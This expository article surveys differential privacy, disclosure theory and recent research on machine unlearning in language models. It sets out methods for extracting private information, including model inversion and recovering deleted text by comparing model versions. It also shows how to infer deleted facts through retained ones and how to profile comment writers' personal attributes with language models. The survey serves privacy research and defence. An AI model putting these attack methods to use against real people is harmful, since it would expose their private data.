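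In *Differential Privacy* (2006), Dwork presented a proof, joint work with Naor, that no useful database can achieve this aim. In her example, a person's exact height is a secret, and a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. An attacker has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This reveals little about her height to someone who doesn't know the average. But if the database gives it as, say, 66 inches, the attacker knows that Gross is 64 inches tall.

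The general argument applies only to a useful release, one that teaches readers something they could not have predicted, because an empty release would achieve Dalenius's aim. The data must also contain a secret that an attacker can't guess in advance or learn from the release alone. The argument allows the attacker any background knowledge, including a hint from someone who has seen the data.

Such an informant can make a hint by combining the secret with what readers will learn from the release. Suppose the secret is the string 1011, and anyone who reads the release can work out the unpredictable string 0110. The informant compares the two strings and writes a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they agree, which gives 1101. Without the release, this hint reveals nothing about the secret, because it fits all 16 possible secrets equally well. A reader of the release compares 1101 with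 0110 in the same way and gets 1011. In Gross's case, the secret is her height, readers learn the average from the release, and the hint is the difference of two inches.

Adding noise to the release doesn't prevent this. Dwork and Naor (2010) show in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that the informant can build error correction into the hint. The reader can then still decode the secret if the noisy answers are close enough to the truth to be useful and unpredictable enough to hide it.

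Encryption can meet a standard much like Dalenius's because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. There is no such distinction with a public database, since the attacker is one of its readers.

Real attackers seldom have an informant who knows the secret and encodes it for them. Dwork and Naor call their attacker "arguably contrived" and say the result is no reason to give up on limiting disclosure. But the result does rule out a promise that holds no matter what readers already know. An agency can make assumptions about what readers know, as the designers of multilevel databases did, or promise something weaker.

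Dwork based her weaker promise on another feature of the example, which is that Gross doesn't have to be in the database. Even if she is, deleting her record would hardly help her, because the average would barely change.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what a system releases. Dwork developed the definition with Frank McSherry. According to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, the discovery that attackers could rebuild databases from noisy totals led directly to it. A randomised system $K$ gives $\varepsilon$-differential privacy if, for any two databases $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ by one person's record, and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

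$$\Pr[K(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[K(D_2) \in S].$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee. Suppose an insurer consults the database before deciding whether to cover Gross, and would turn her down with probability 10% if her record were not in it. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105, so including her record can raise that probability to at most about 11%. With $\varepsilon=1$, the limit is about 27%. With $\varepsilon=5$, the factor is about 148, which gives no useful limit in this case.

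A system can achieve this by adding noise in proportion to the most that one record could change the answer, which is 1 for a count. Dwork's method draws the noise from a distribution in which an error of $x$ has probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon|x|}$. Suppose 100 people in the database have some property if Gross's record is included, and 99 if it isn't. To report 105, the system needs an error of 5 in the first case and 6 in the second. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, these errors have probabilities proportional to $e^{-0.5}$ and $e^{-0.6}$, so the first is $e^{0.1}$ times as likely as the second, exactly the factor the definition allows.

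The standard deviation of this noise is $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$, or about 14 people. The amount of noise does not depend on the size of the group, so it hardly matters in a count of a million but makes a count of ten useless. If each person appears in only one cell of a table, each cell needs no more noise than a single count would. But if one person could affect 100 separate counts, each count needs 100 times as much noise for the same overall guarantee.

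### How losses add up

If a system makes one release with $\varepsilon_1$ and another with $\varepsilon_2$, the two together satisfy differential privacy with $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$. The system draws fresh noise each time, so the probability of a particular pair of outputs is a product. One person's record can change the two parts of that product by factors of at most $e^{\varepsilon_1}$ and $e^{\varepsilon_2}$, and

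$$e^{\varepsilon_1} \times e^{\varepsilon_2} = e^{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}.$$

Ten releases with $\varepsilon=0.1$ therefore have a total $\varepsilon$ of 1, and the limit on the probability that the insurer refuses Gross rises from 11% to 27%. The rule still holds if an attacker chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. It also covers organisations that don't know about each other's releases, like the two hospitals with a patient in common.

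The rule doesn't prevent an averaging attack, but it measures the privacy loss. If an attacker asks for the same count 100 times at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and gets fresh noise each time, the typical error of the average falls from 14 people to 1.4. The total $\varepsilon$ is then 10, so one record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to about 22,000. To keep a meaningful guarantee, the system has to stop answering or add more noise to each answer.

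In *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues reject critics' complaint that differential privacy therefore imposes a rigid limit on research. They argue that $\varepsilon$ only measures the risk, and that an agency can decide a further release is worth a higher total. The threat of reconstruction prevents any method, not just differential privacy, from answering every question accurately.

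The definition applies to every possible pair of databases, so it covers even an attacker who knows everyone else's record. It also limits the kind of test that Homer and colleagues developed for genetic studies, because the attacker can't tell with much confidence whether a particular person's record is in the data.

Differential privacy does not protect Terry Gross from an attacker who has heard that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If the database covers many Lithuanian women, a small amount of noise hides the effect of each woman's record but leaves the average almost exact, so the attacker can closely estimate Gross's height. Dwork acknowledges that a harmful disclosure can still occur, but differential privacy guarantees that the presence of Gross's own data won't be what causes it.

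### The smoker and the insurer

Supporters of differential privacy usually defend this choice with the example of smoking. Jarmin and colleagues cite CPS-I, a large American study from the 1950s to the 1970s that established the link between smoking and cancer. Insurers may have raised their prices for smokers as a result. A smoker who never took part could lose money, but only because the study had discovered something about smokers in general.

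For a smoker who did take part, the insurer's new belief comes partly from the general finding and partly from his own record. Suppose an insurer put a smoker's risk of cancer at 5% before a study and at 15% afterwards. If the researchers had left out this one smoker, the estimate might have been 14.99%. Dalenius's definition counts the whole increase of ten percentage points as disclosure, while differential privacy limits only the 0.01 points that came from his record.

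Dwork and colleagues call learning such a connection "the attack that isn't", because discovering facts about populations is the purpose of statistics. They contrast it with reconstruction, which works for any pattern of secrets, even one unrelated to people's other characteristics. An attacker who recovers such secrets must be getting them from the records themselves.

The distinction is less clear for small groups. Jarmin and colleagues imagine a dataset showing that all ten 43-year-old Asian Hispanic men in a zip code have cancer. They count this as a breach of confidentiality, though it is also a general statement about a group. Differential privacy's guarantee weakens gradually as a group grows, with no fixed boundary between a group and a population. The records of $c$ people together can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to $e^{c\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$,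 the limit is about 2.7 for the ten men and about 22,000 for a group of 100. Dwork expects the protection to disappear as groups grow, because the purpose is to publish information about large groups.

### When records are related

Kifer and Machanavajjhala objected in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011) that limiting the effect of one record may not limit what an attacker learns about the person, because other people's records can contain the same information. Suppose ten people share a house, and an infection spreads to all of them or none. A system reports the number of infected residents with $\varepsilon=1$. Each person's record changes the count by only 1, but the true count is either 0 or 10, and the typical error is about 1.4. An attacker who guesses "all infected" if the reported number is above 5, and "none" otherwise, is right 99.7% of the time.

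*Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2016) calculates how much such relationships can weaken the limit on what an attacker can infer. For identical twins, a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ becomes $2\varepsilon$, because a database in which the twins' genes differ can't exist. If all $n$ records in a database are perfectly correlated, the guarantee can become $n\varepsilon$. For the house, the guarantee is 10, and hiding the infection would take about ten times as much noise, which would make the count useless.

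Kifer and Machanavajjhala conclude that nobody can offer both privacy and useful data without assumptions about how the data were generated. In one of their further examples, Bob joins a social network and may introduce friends to each other. Their new connections remain if the network deletes his record, so his friends' records still contain traces of his participation. In another, an agency has already published exact figures that reveal the differences between 100 cells of a table, and it then publishes all 100 counts with noise. An attacker can use each noisy count to estimate any one cell, and averaging the 100 estimates makes the error ten times smaller. Differential privacy's rule for adding up privacy losses doesn't cover this combination, because the earlier exact figures did not satisfy differential privacy.

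Researchers disagreed about whether these examples reveal a hidden assumption in differential privacy. Some papers claimed that the definition requires independent records, or an attacker who knows every record but one, while others claimed that it requires neither. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) cites papers on both sides and traces the disagreement to confusing correlation with causation.

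Tschantz and colleagues give the example of a mother and son, Ada and Byron, who consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Each one's record would reveal something about the other's genes. The published result could therefore reveal information about Ada through both records, so differential privacy with $\varepsilon$ doesn't limit what an attacker infers about her to $\varepsilon$. But altering only Ada's record wouldn't change Byron's, so the effect on the result would stay within $\varepsilon$ however closely the two are related. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that differential privacy limits a record's effect on the result, and that this requires no assumption about other records.

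They also consider changing Ada's genes instead of her record, which could alter the result by up to $2\varepsilon$ because Byron inherits his genes partly from her. Changing Byron's genes would affect only his own record. They connect this to McSherry's distinction between secrets "about you" and secrets "from you". Ada's genes are a secret about her that she can't control, while her survey answer is a secret from her that she can withhold.

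This settles the mathematical question, but not whether the guarantee is enough for Ada, since she can't withhold Byron's answer. Some researchers have therefore looked for stronger guarantees. *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect* (2025) still describes the original definition as meaningful only for independent records. It reports earlier work that adds more noise when records are more closely related, and work that protects only a chosen subset of records. Setting the noise this way requires a model of how the records are related, so the system again depends on assumptions about the data.

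### Predicting genes from a prescription

Fredrikson and colleagues brought the dispute to machine learning in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014). They studied models that recommend doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose depends on a patient's age, size and other characteristics, and on variants of certain genes. An attacker who has the model, some basic facts about a patient and the patient's usual dose can try each possible genotype and see which one best fits the dose. For example, if the model recommends 5 milligrams a day for one variant and 3 for another, a patient who takes 3 probably has the second.

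Fredrikson and colleagues called this model inversion and treated it as a threat to patients' privacy. OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography* lists it under attribute inference. The researchers also trained models with differential privacy and found that a low enough $\varepsilon$ prevented the attack. But in simulated clinical trials, the doses from those models raised patients' risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

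McSherry replied in 2016 that this was statistical inference, not a leak of the patients' data. The link between genes and dose also holds for people who were never in the study, so an attacker can use the model against them too. On this view, protection unsurprisingly made treatment worse, because the noise had to obscure the relationship that doctors need to choose a dose.

The same argument came up again in 2021, before the Census Bureau had finalised the noise system for its 2020 census tables. Kenny and colleagues used data on about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina to test whether the noise stopped people from predicting ethnicity from names and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate with the noisy data as with the 2010 data, and the researchers concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

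Their method combines how common a surname is in each ethnic group with the make-up of the neighbourhood. Suppose a surname belongs to 0.1% of people in group A and 0.01% in group B. On a block where half the residents belong to each group, the chance that someone with that name is in group A is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.5}{0.001 \times 0.5 + 0.0001 \times 0.5} = \frac{10}{11},$$

or about 91%. If the same person moves to a block where only a tenth of the residents are in group A, the figure falls to 53%.

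In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) replied that the test had shown the system working as intended. The prediction changes when the person moves, so in their view it describes a relationship between names, places and ethnicity, not the individual. They compared it to telling a 40-year-old smoker that he has a raised risk of cancer, based on research done before he was born. They wrote that to call this a violation of his privacy would be "to define science to be a privacy attack".

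Their point about the evidence is convincing. A predictor that works equally well on people outside the data can't show that the noise failed to protect those inside it. But the warfarin patient may not want an employer to know about the gene, and it matters little to the patient whether the information came from their own record or from thousands of others. Jarmin and colleagues accept that such inferences can cause harm but would deal with that harm separately. They expect that the Census Bureau would probably withdraw a product if it learned that the main users were foreign intelligence agencies trying to manipulate US elections, even if no confidential answer were at risk.

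### Comparing an attack with prediction

As with the census attack, an attribute inference attack has to be compared with ordinary prediction. Jayaraman and Evans made this comparison in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022), where imputation means filling gaps in a record using patterns in other records. They gave attackers part of a person's record and compared how well they could infer a missing sensitive value with and without access to a model trained on the full records.

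Earlier attacks revealed no more than an attacker could impute without the model from the knowledge of the population that the attacks required. Attacks that could only query the model rarely did better than imputation. But Jayaraman and Evans also developed attacks that examined the model's internals, and these reliably identified some people with the sensitive value whom imputation would have missed.

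Training the models with differential privacy did not remove this risk, nor did leaving the most vulnerable records out of the training data. If an attack works on someone whose record was left out, the attacker must be using a pattern that the model learned from other people. Differential privacy allows this, but the attacker has still gained something from the model.

### Two baselines

The disputes come down to what an inference should be compared with. Write $s$ for a person's secret, $A$ for what the attacker already knows, $R$ for the actual release and $R'$ for what the same system would have released without that person's record. One comparison is between

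$$\Pr(s \mid A, R) \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr(s \mid A, R').$$

Here the baseline is the world without this record. The other comparison is between

$$\Pr(s \mid A, R) \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr(s \mid A),$$

where the baseline is the world without the knowledge that the release provides.

Jarmin and colleagues explain the difference with a medical analogy. Comparing an attacker's beliefs before and after a release is like comparing a patient's risk of death before and after a treatment. Comparing releases with and without a person's record is like comparing patients who got the treatment with patients who got a placebo, because both comparisons hold everything else constant.

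The world without the record is the easier baseline to use. Differential privacy limits the difference between releases with and without the record for every attacker, so an agency doesn't have to guess what each attacker believes. For the other baseline, the agency has to specify the attacker's beliefs and calculate how the release would change them, which can be slow and inaccurate for a large database. If it estimates those beliefs from the confidential data, publishing them for others to check could disclose confidential information. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) adds the objection from the smoking example, that this baseline treats every scientific finding as a violation.

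Jarmin and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Census Bureau, concluded that no method of measuring disclosure risk can meet every reasonable requirement, but that comparing outcomes with and without a given record meets the most. One of their requirements is that general findings must not count as breaches, which rules out from the start the goal of keeping such findings unknown. This requirement suits an agency whose job is to publish general findings, but not someone who wants to keep a fact from becoming known at all.

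The usual standard for unlearning is a model retrained from scratch without someone's records. If the remaining records still imply a fact that the removed records revealed, the retrained model meets this standard, but an attacker can learn the fact from it.

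## 2021 to 2026: deleted personal facts that language models can still infer

A language model that has lost a personal fact may still hold other facts that imply it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fictitious mother and son. A developer makes a model forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but the model still answers that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. Anyone who asks about both relationships can conclude that Wyatt is Camila's child.

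The rule behind this inference is

$$(X, \text{husband}, Z) \text{ and } (Y, \text{father}, Z) \;\to\; (X, \text{child}, Y).$$

Under this rule, if X's husband is Y's father, then Y is X's child. The rule can fail in real families, since Wyatt might be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage, but Wu and colleagues treat their rules as certain.

### Superficial and deep unlearning

Write $K$ for the facts a model knows and $R$ for a set of rules. The deductive closure $\Omega(K,R)$ contains all the facts in $K$ and everything that follows from them under the rules, in one step or several. If an unlearning method removes a set of facts $U$, it has deeply unlearned the target fact $k$ when

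$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R).$$

If the model no longer states $k$ but $k$ still follows from what remains, the unlearning is only superficial.

A developer could meet this condition by erasing everything the model knows. Wu and colleagues therefore also define a minimal deep unlearning set, in which putting back any of the removed facts would make the target deducible again. Suppose the model also knows that Camila is Wyatt's mother, that Wyatt has a sister, and that Camila is the sister's mother. The fact that Camila is Wyatt's mother is the target stated in the other direction, so it has to go. The developer must also remove one of the two facts about Xavier and one of the two about the sister. That makes four facts, including the target, and there are four ways to choose them. As with the secret salaries in a multilevel database, the developer has to block every way of deducing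 the target, and blocking each one means removing a harmless fact.

Two measures show how well a method does this. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed. If there are several minimal sets, recall uses the one the method came closest to removing. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model kept. A method that removed the target, the fact about Wyatt's mother and the fact about Camila's husband, but neither fact about the sister, would have a recall of 75%. The target would still follow from the facts about the sister, so blocking the deduction requires a recall of 100%.

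### A test on an invented family

Wu and colleagues invented 100 people from four generations, with 400 facts about family relationships and 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs. They also wrote 48 rules that connect the family relationships. They trained four language models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on the facts, then tried to remove 55 of the family relationships, one at a time.

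They compared four unlearning methods. Gradient ascent reverses training to make the right answer less likely. Negative preference optimization has the same aim but limits how far the model drifts from the original. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to overlearn the target, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. The fourth method, Who's Harry Potter, also uses an overtrained copy, but only to lower the probability of words the copy favours.

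None of these methods reached 80% on both measures for any of the models. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 came closest. When its settings were strong enough for a recall of at least 80%, deleting one family relationship left the model with an average of 77% of the other facts it had learned about these people. With settings that preserved at least 80% of the other facts, recall averaged 75%.

Removing only the target was much easier, and gradient ascent could do it with little loss. Deep unlearning is harder partly because deleting a single relationship can require removing more than ten facts. The damage was also concentrated near the target: on the two Llama models, gradient ascent at high recall preserved more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

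The larger models did better, perhaps because they represented the connections between facts better. But all four models are small by current standards, and the test included a complete list of facts and rules, which nobody has for a real model.

### Facts that only suggest the answer

Real-world facts often support a conclusion without proving it. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) imagine a model from which the identity of a company's chief executive has been removed. The model may still contain the facts that one person oversees the company's operations, attends its board meetings and signs its executive decisions. No fixed rule proves from these facts that the person is the chief executive, but most readers would guess it.

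To include such evidence, Wei and colleagues took facts from YAGO3-10, a knowledge base of more than a million facts built largely from Wikipedia. For each of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, they chose 200 facts that the model knew and tried to remove them. They then asked the model about related facts, allowing it to answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". They kept a related fact if the model chose "yes" and its uncertainty was at most 1 bit, which still allows an even split between "yes" and one other answer. They used the kept facts to build chains of up to three steps that linked the two parts of each fact they had tried to remove.

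Another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, acted as the attacker. It read the facts that the model still held and rated from 0 to 5 how confidently someone could infer the target from them. The score for an unlearning method is the average of

$$\frac{\text{rating before} - \text{rating after}}{\text{rating before}},$$

so a score of 1 means that the target facts were no longer inferable at all.

In most of the tests, counting related facts lowered the score by at least 20% compared with checking only the target. Negative preference optimization scored 0.69 on one version of Llama 3 when the attacker considered only the target, and 0.59 when the attacker could also use related facts. The model still gave its original answers to 94% of questions about nearby facts. SCRUB scored 0.96 and 0.66 in the same two tests, but it left many inferences possible even though the model kept only 15% of its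 answers about nearby facts.

One of the deleted facts was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, an office complex in Toronto. After unlearning, the model's answers about this were uncertain, but two related facts remained in the model: the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties, and that company owns Brookfield Place. o4-mini inferred the deleted fact from these two. An architect can be known for other work for the same client, so the inference is plausible but not certain, and a check based only on strict rules would have missed it.

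Wei and colleagues compared o4-mini's ratings for 50 targets with those of three doctoral students, and the ratings agreed closely on average. The model sometimes missed inferences that took several steps, while the students missed some when they had 50 to 100 supporting facts to read. Both kinds of mistake make unlearning look more successful than it was.

### Breaking the paths in larger models

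Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tested deep unlearning on two much larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using facts about characters in the Harry Potter novels. For instance, a model that no longer states that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still state that Arthur Weasley is the father of both.

Their method first looks for supporting paths, which are chains of facts that connect the two people in the target. It queries the model about each person, then about the names in the answers and further names decoded from the model's intermediate layers. Another language model discards paths that don't support the target. From the remaining facts, the method selects a minimum cut, the set with the lowest total weight that breaks every path it found. Each fact's weight is the model's confidence in it, so the method tends to remove facts with lower confidence.

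Wang and colleagues compared this with removing only the targets and with removing every supporting fact they had found. They chose 100 targets per model and used five unlearning methods. The table gives the averages over those methods:

| What the developer removes | Qwen: unlearning score | Qwen: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma: unlearning score | Gemma: nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
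| The targets only | 0.76 | 89% | 0.41 | 92% |
| The targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 67% | 0.80 | 39% |
| The targets and a minimum cut | 0.92 | 79% | 0.63 | 90% |

On Qwen, the minimum cut achieved most of the benefit of removing every supporting fact and did about half the damage. On Gemma, it did hardly more damage than removing the targets alone, but it left many more paths intact than on Qwen. With two of the five methods, removing every supporting fact gave Gemma a perfect unlearning score of 1.00, but the model scored zero on a reasoning test and all of its nearby answers changed.

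The score measures how far unlearning weakened the supporting paths. If the model now gets any fact on a path wrong, Wang and colleagues count that path as fully broken. Otherwise, they score it by the proportional fall in the model's confidence in the least certain fact on the path. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 gives a score of one third. They average the scores over the paths for each target and then over the targets.

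The researchers did not test whether the model, or someone using it, could work out the deleted fact again. The average score can hide a failure to protect that fact. If a target has ten paths and unlearning breaks nine, the score is 0.9, but an attacker may need only the tenth. The researchers also measured the model's knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the wrong option might still use the fact in another context.

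Unlearning became less effective as the number of targets grew. For Qwen with a minimum cut, the average score was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. The score for one of the five methods fell from almost 1.00 to 0.49. Wang and colleagues suggest that their search may have missed more of the paths for the additional targets. With 100 targets, it found 1,376 valid paths in Gemma, about half the 2,794 found by a search of their reference network of Harry Potter facts. Cutting the known paths won't necessarily break the others. A company that receives thousands of erasure requests would also have to remove far more than 200 facts.

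The results also depended on how the researchers changed the model. In a further test on Qwen, they trained a small set of additional weights and left the original ones unchanged, which takes fewer computing resources. With three of the five methods, removing only the targets then gave a negative score, meaning the paths to the deleted facts had become stronger on average.

### Comparing a model before and after deletion

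Deletion can itself create an inference channel if someone has access to the model from both before and after it, just as comparing a college's salary totals from before and after it hires someone reveals the new employee's salary. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* that a similar comparison works on classifiers, which are machine learning models that assign an input to one of several categories and report a probability for each category.

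Their attacker has a particular record and wants to know whether a model's owner used it for training and later deleted it. The attacker gives the record to the original and updated versions of the model and compares the probabilities they output. To learn how deletion changes these probabilities, the attacker first trains similar models on other data and removes some of their training records. As with the averages from genetic studies, knowing that someone's record was included can reveal a diagnosis.

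Chen and colleagues measured the attack's success as the probability that it scores a deleted record higher than one the model was never trained on. Guessing would achieve 0.5. On a well-trained decision tree, an ordinary attack that used only the original model did little better than guessing, while the attack that compared the original and retrained models achieved 0.89. The original model's outputs were much the same for its training records as for any others, so an attacker could learn little about which records it was trained on until the owner deleted one. Retraining from scratch doesn't prevent this attack, because the retrained model is one of the two being compared.

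For language models, the comparison can recover deleted text. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, assume that the original model's predictions are a blend of the retrained model's predictions and the patterns in the deleted text. An attacker who knows the first two can estimate the third. If $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities that the two models give to a possible next word, the estimate is

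$$\log q = \log p_{\text{new}} + w\,(\log p_{\text{old}} - \log p_{\text{new}}),$$

up to a constant. The number $w$ sets how strongly the attack exaggerates the difference between the models.

Suppose a deleted medical record continues with the word "asthma". The old model gives "asthma" a probability of 30% and "diabetes" 40%, while the new one gives them 10% and 45%. "Diabetes" is the more likely word under both models. With $w=2$, the estimate is proportional to $p_{\text{old}}^2/p_{\text{new}}$, which is 0.90 for "asthma" and 0.36 for "diabetes". The attack selects "asthma" because deletion made that word much less likely.

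In the experiments, the attacker knew the first half of each deleted passage and tried to reproduce the rest word for word. On a standard set of test texts with Phi-1.5, a small model, the attacker succeeded for 0.4% of passages using only the retrained model, 10.1% using only the old model, and 22.4% using both. With Llama 2, the figures were 1.3%, 38.4% and 43.8%. Most of the leak from Llama 2 therefore came from the old model, and the deletion made the leak somewhat worse. The researchers note that people who download a model's weights often keep earlier versions. An attacker without the weights could use probabilities saved from the old model before the deletion.

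Comparing a model's versions from before and after a deletion can also expose people who never asked for deletion. In *Dual-View Inference Attack*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider a user who requests the deletion of some records and then compares the two versions to learn about other people's records. They argue that the second version gives this user more information whenever deletion affects the remaining training records differently from records that were never in the training data. In one experiment, they removed 5% of an image classifier's training images. The classifier's predictions usually changed less for the remaining training images than for images it had never seen, because it had memorised the training images. If a prediction barely changes, an attacker therefore has evidence that the image is still in the training data.

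Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, built an attack that classifies records as deleted, kept or never used in training. They tested it mainly on image classifiers, but also on Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter language model they had trained to classify texts. After they removed 2% of the texts and retrained the model, the attack classified 74% of records correctly in a collection of sentences and 64% in a collection of news documents. Random guessing would get a third right. Commercial language models are thousands of times larger and write free text, so these percentages may not carry over to them.

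Fu and colleagues also report that kept records became easier to detect with an ordinary attack on a single version of the model. In one collection of images, the attack recognised 76% of the kept images as training data before deletion and 83% after retraining, possibly because the retrained model fits the remaining data more closely. These percentages do not measure how often the attack mistook other images for training data.

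With differential privacy at $\varepsilon=5$, the attack on Pythia sorted only 34% of the sentences correctly, about the same as guessing, but the model's accuracy on new sentences fell from 46% to 31%. A milder defence, which switches off random parts of the model during training, reduced the attack's accuracy to 50% and the model's to 42%.

### Guessing personal details from ordinary text

A language model can also infer facts about people who were never in its training data. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) quotes an anonymous comment about a "nasty intersection" where the writer always gets stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 concluded that the writer lives in Melbourne, a city known for this manoeuvre. The comment is the released data, and the model supplies the background knowledge and makes the inference.

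Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles. They had nine language models infer up to eight attributes of each writer: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its first three guesses included the right answer about 95% of the time. They estimate that the inference cost a hundredth as much as paying people to do the same work.

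The researchers decided the correct answers by reading the profiles themselves, and could search the internet in difficult cases. The score therefore measures agreement with careful human readers on attributes those readers could find. It doesn't show how often a model would be right about someone who reveals little. The researchers also chose discussion groups where people were likely to mention personal details. But they found that the models had memorised almost none of the comments, so the results reflect inference rather than recall.

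Unlearning offers no protection here, because the personal information is in the prompt. To stop the model from placing the writer in Melbourne, a developer would have to remove the fact that the city is known for hook turns, which is harmless information that visitors can use. Removing names and other obvious identifiers from the text doesn't solve the problem either. After Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool, the models could still infer many attributes from local expressions and other context.

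Later papers build on this work. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) adapts the same instructions to test a way of protecting text. *GraphProfiler* (2026) organises what a person has written into a network of facts and links each inference to the texts that support it. Its instructions for guessing directly, without the network, tell the model to answer "Unknown" if the texts don't support an inference and not to guess from stereotypes, which makes it easier to tell a real clue from a lucky guess.

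The person's own AI assistant can also leak private information. *InferPriv* (2026) gives an attacker only an outgoing message and up to three guesses at a private attribute of the sender. A request for a particular meal doesn't itself count as a disclosure, but a medical condition the attacker infers from it does. According to *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), such leaks can also accumulate across conversations. Someone might mention a regular clinic appointment one week and a change of diet the next, each of which reveals little alone.

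### Judging a model by its answers

In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) argue that retraining is the wrong standard for unlearning because a retrained model can still reveal whatever its remaining data imply. They cite language models that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels but could still infer a lot about the stories from sources such as Wikipedia.

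They also tested an image classifier. After they retrained it without certain images, it identified 33% of those images correctly, down from 84%. But they also had each version list plausible labels for every image, with lists long enough to include the right label about 95% of the time on ordinary images. The retrained model's lists included the right label for the removed images almost as often as the original model's lists did. This is weaker evidence of remaining knowledge if the lists had grown longer, since a longer list is more likely to include the right label by chance.

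Alkhatib and colleagues ask whether a person would prefer a model that never trained on their data but may reveal private information about them, or one that did train on the data but is certified not to reveal it. They favour the certified model. They propose that a developer set two limits, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and show by statistical testing that

$$\Pr(\text{acceptable answer} \mid \text{material to keep}) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

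$$\Pr(\text{no acceptable answer} \mid \text{material to forget}) \ge \beta.$$

An "acceptable" answer here is one that meets a test the developer has chosen, such as giving the correct information. With $\beta=0.99$, the model would reveal the material it was meant to forget in at most 1% of cases. Of the two baselines for judging a disclosure, this limit is closer to the one that counts anything people can learn from the model than to the one that counts only what they learned because of one person's record.

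The proposal would count a model's inferences as failures if they appeared in its answers. But the history of query auditing suggests that testing each answer separately could miss a deleted fact that several answers reveal together. The model could say that Camila's husband is Xavier and that Wyatt's father is Xavier, because neither answer contains the deleted fact. The limit also applies to the average case, not to a determined attacker. If each of 100 attempts had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may ask questions unlike those in the developer's test, and point to statistical methods that allow for such differences.

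### Inference in European data protection law

The European Union's data protection authorities have treated inference as a privacy risk since at least 2014, when their joint advisory body, the Article 29 Working Party, named it as one of three risks that anonymised data must avoid. The other two were singling a person out and linking records about the same person. The Working Party defined inference as deducing, with significant probability, the value of an attribute from the values of other attributes.

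In December 2024, the Working Party's successor, the European Data Protection Board, applied similar reasoning to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. The Board considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training data from the model, or obtain such data by asking it questions, even unintentionally. Regulators must consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. On this test, a developer can't call a model anonymous just because it refuses to state a personal fact directly.

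The Board's test concerns people whose data went into the model, so it doesn't settle the case of the commenter in Melbourne. But whoever uses a model to profile the commenter may be processing personal data, which the GDPR defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Staab and colleagues consider all eight of their attributes personal data. How strictly courts will apply the law to language models is still uncertain. Xu and colleagues report that Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, but that a court set the decision aside after the company challenged it.

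Alkhatib and colleagues' proposal also faces a legal difficulty, because the law regulates how organisations process personal data as well as what their systems reveal. A company that had no right to use someone's records might break the law even if its model never revealed anything from them. Alkhatib and colleagues accept this and recommend separate work on removing the influence of such records from the weights.

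### What a model lacks that a database has

Designers of secure databases could list the columns and write down the dependencies they knew about. A language model has no comparable list of the facts it encodes, and checking every conceivable fact would take too long, so Wei and colleagues had to take possible facts from an outside knowledge base. An attacker can still use any connection that the knowledge base lacks or the search doesn't reach.

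Whether a model holds a fact is a matter of degree. It may answer one wording of a question correctly and another incorrectly, or be only 60% confident. When Wei and colleagues required more confidence before counting a fact, they found fewer supporting facts and unlearning looked more successful, although an attacker could still have used the weaker evidence. But a developer who tried to remove every fact that makes a target slightly more likely would soon remove almost everything, which is why Pappachan and colleagues left weak correlations out of their database system.

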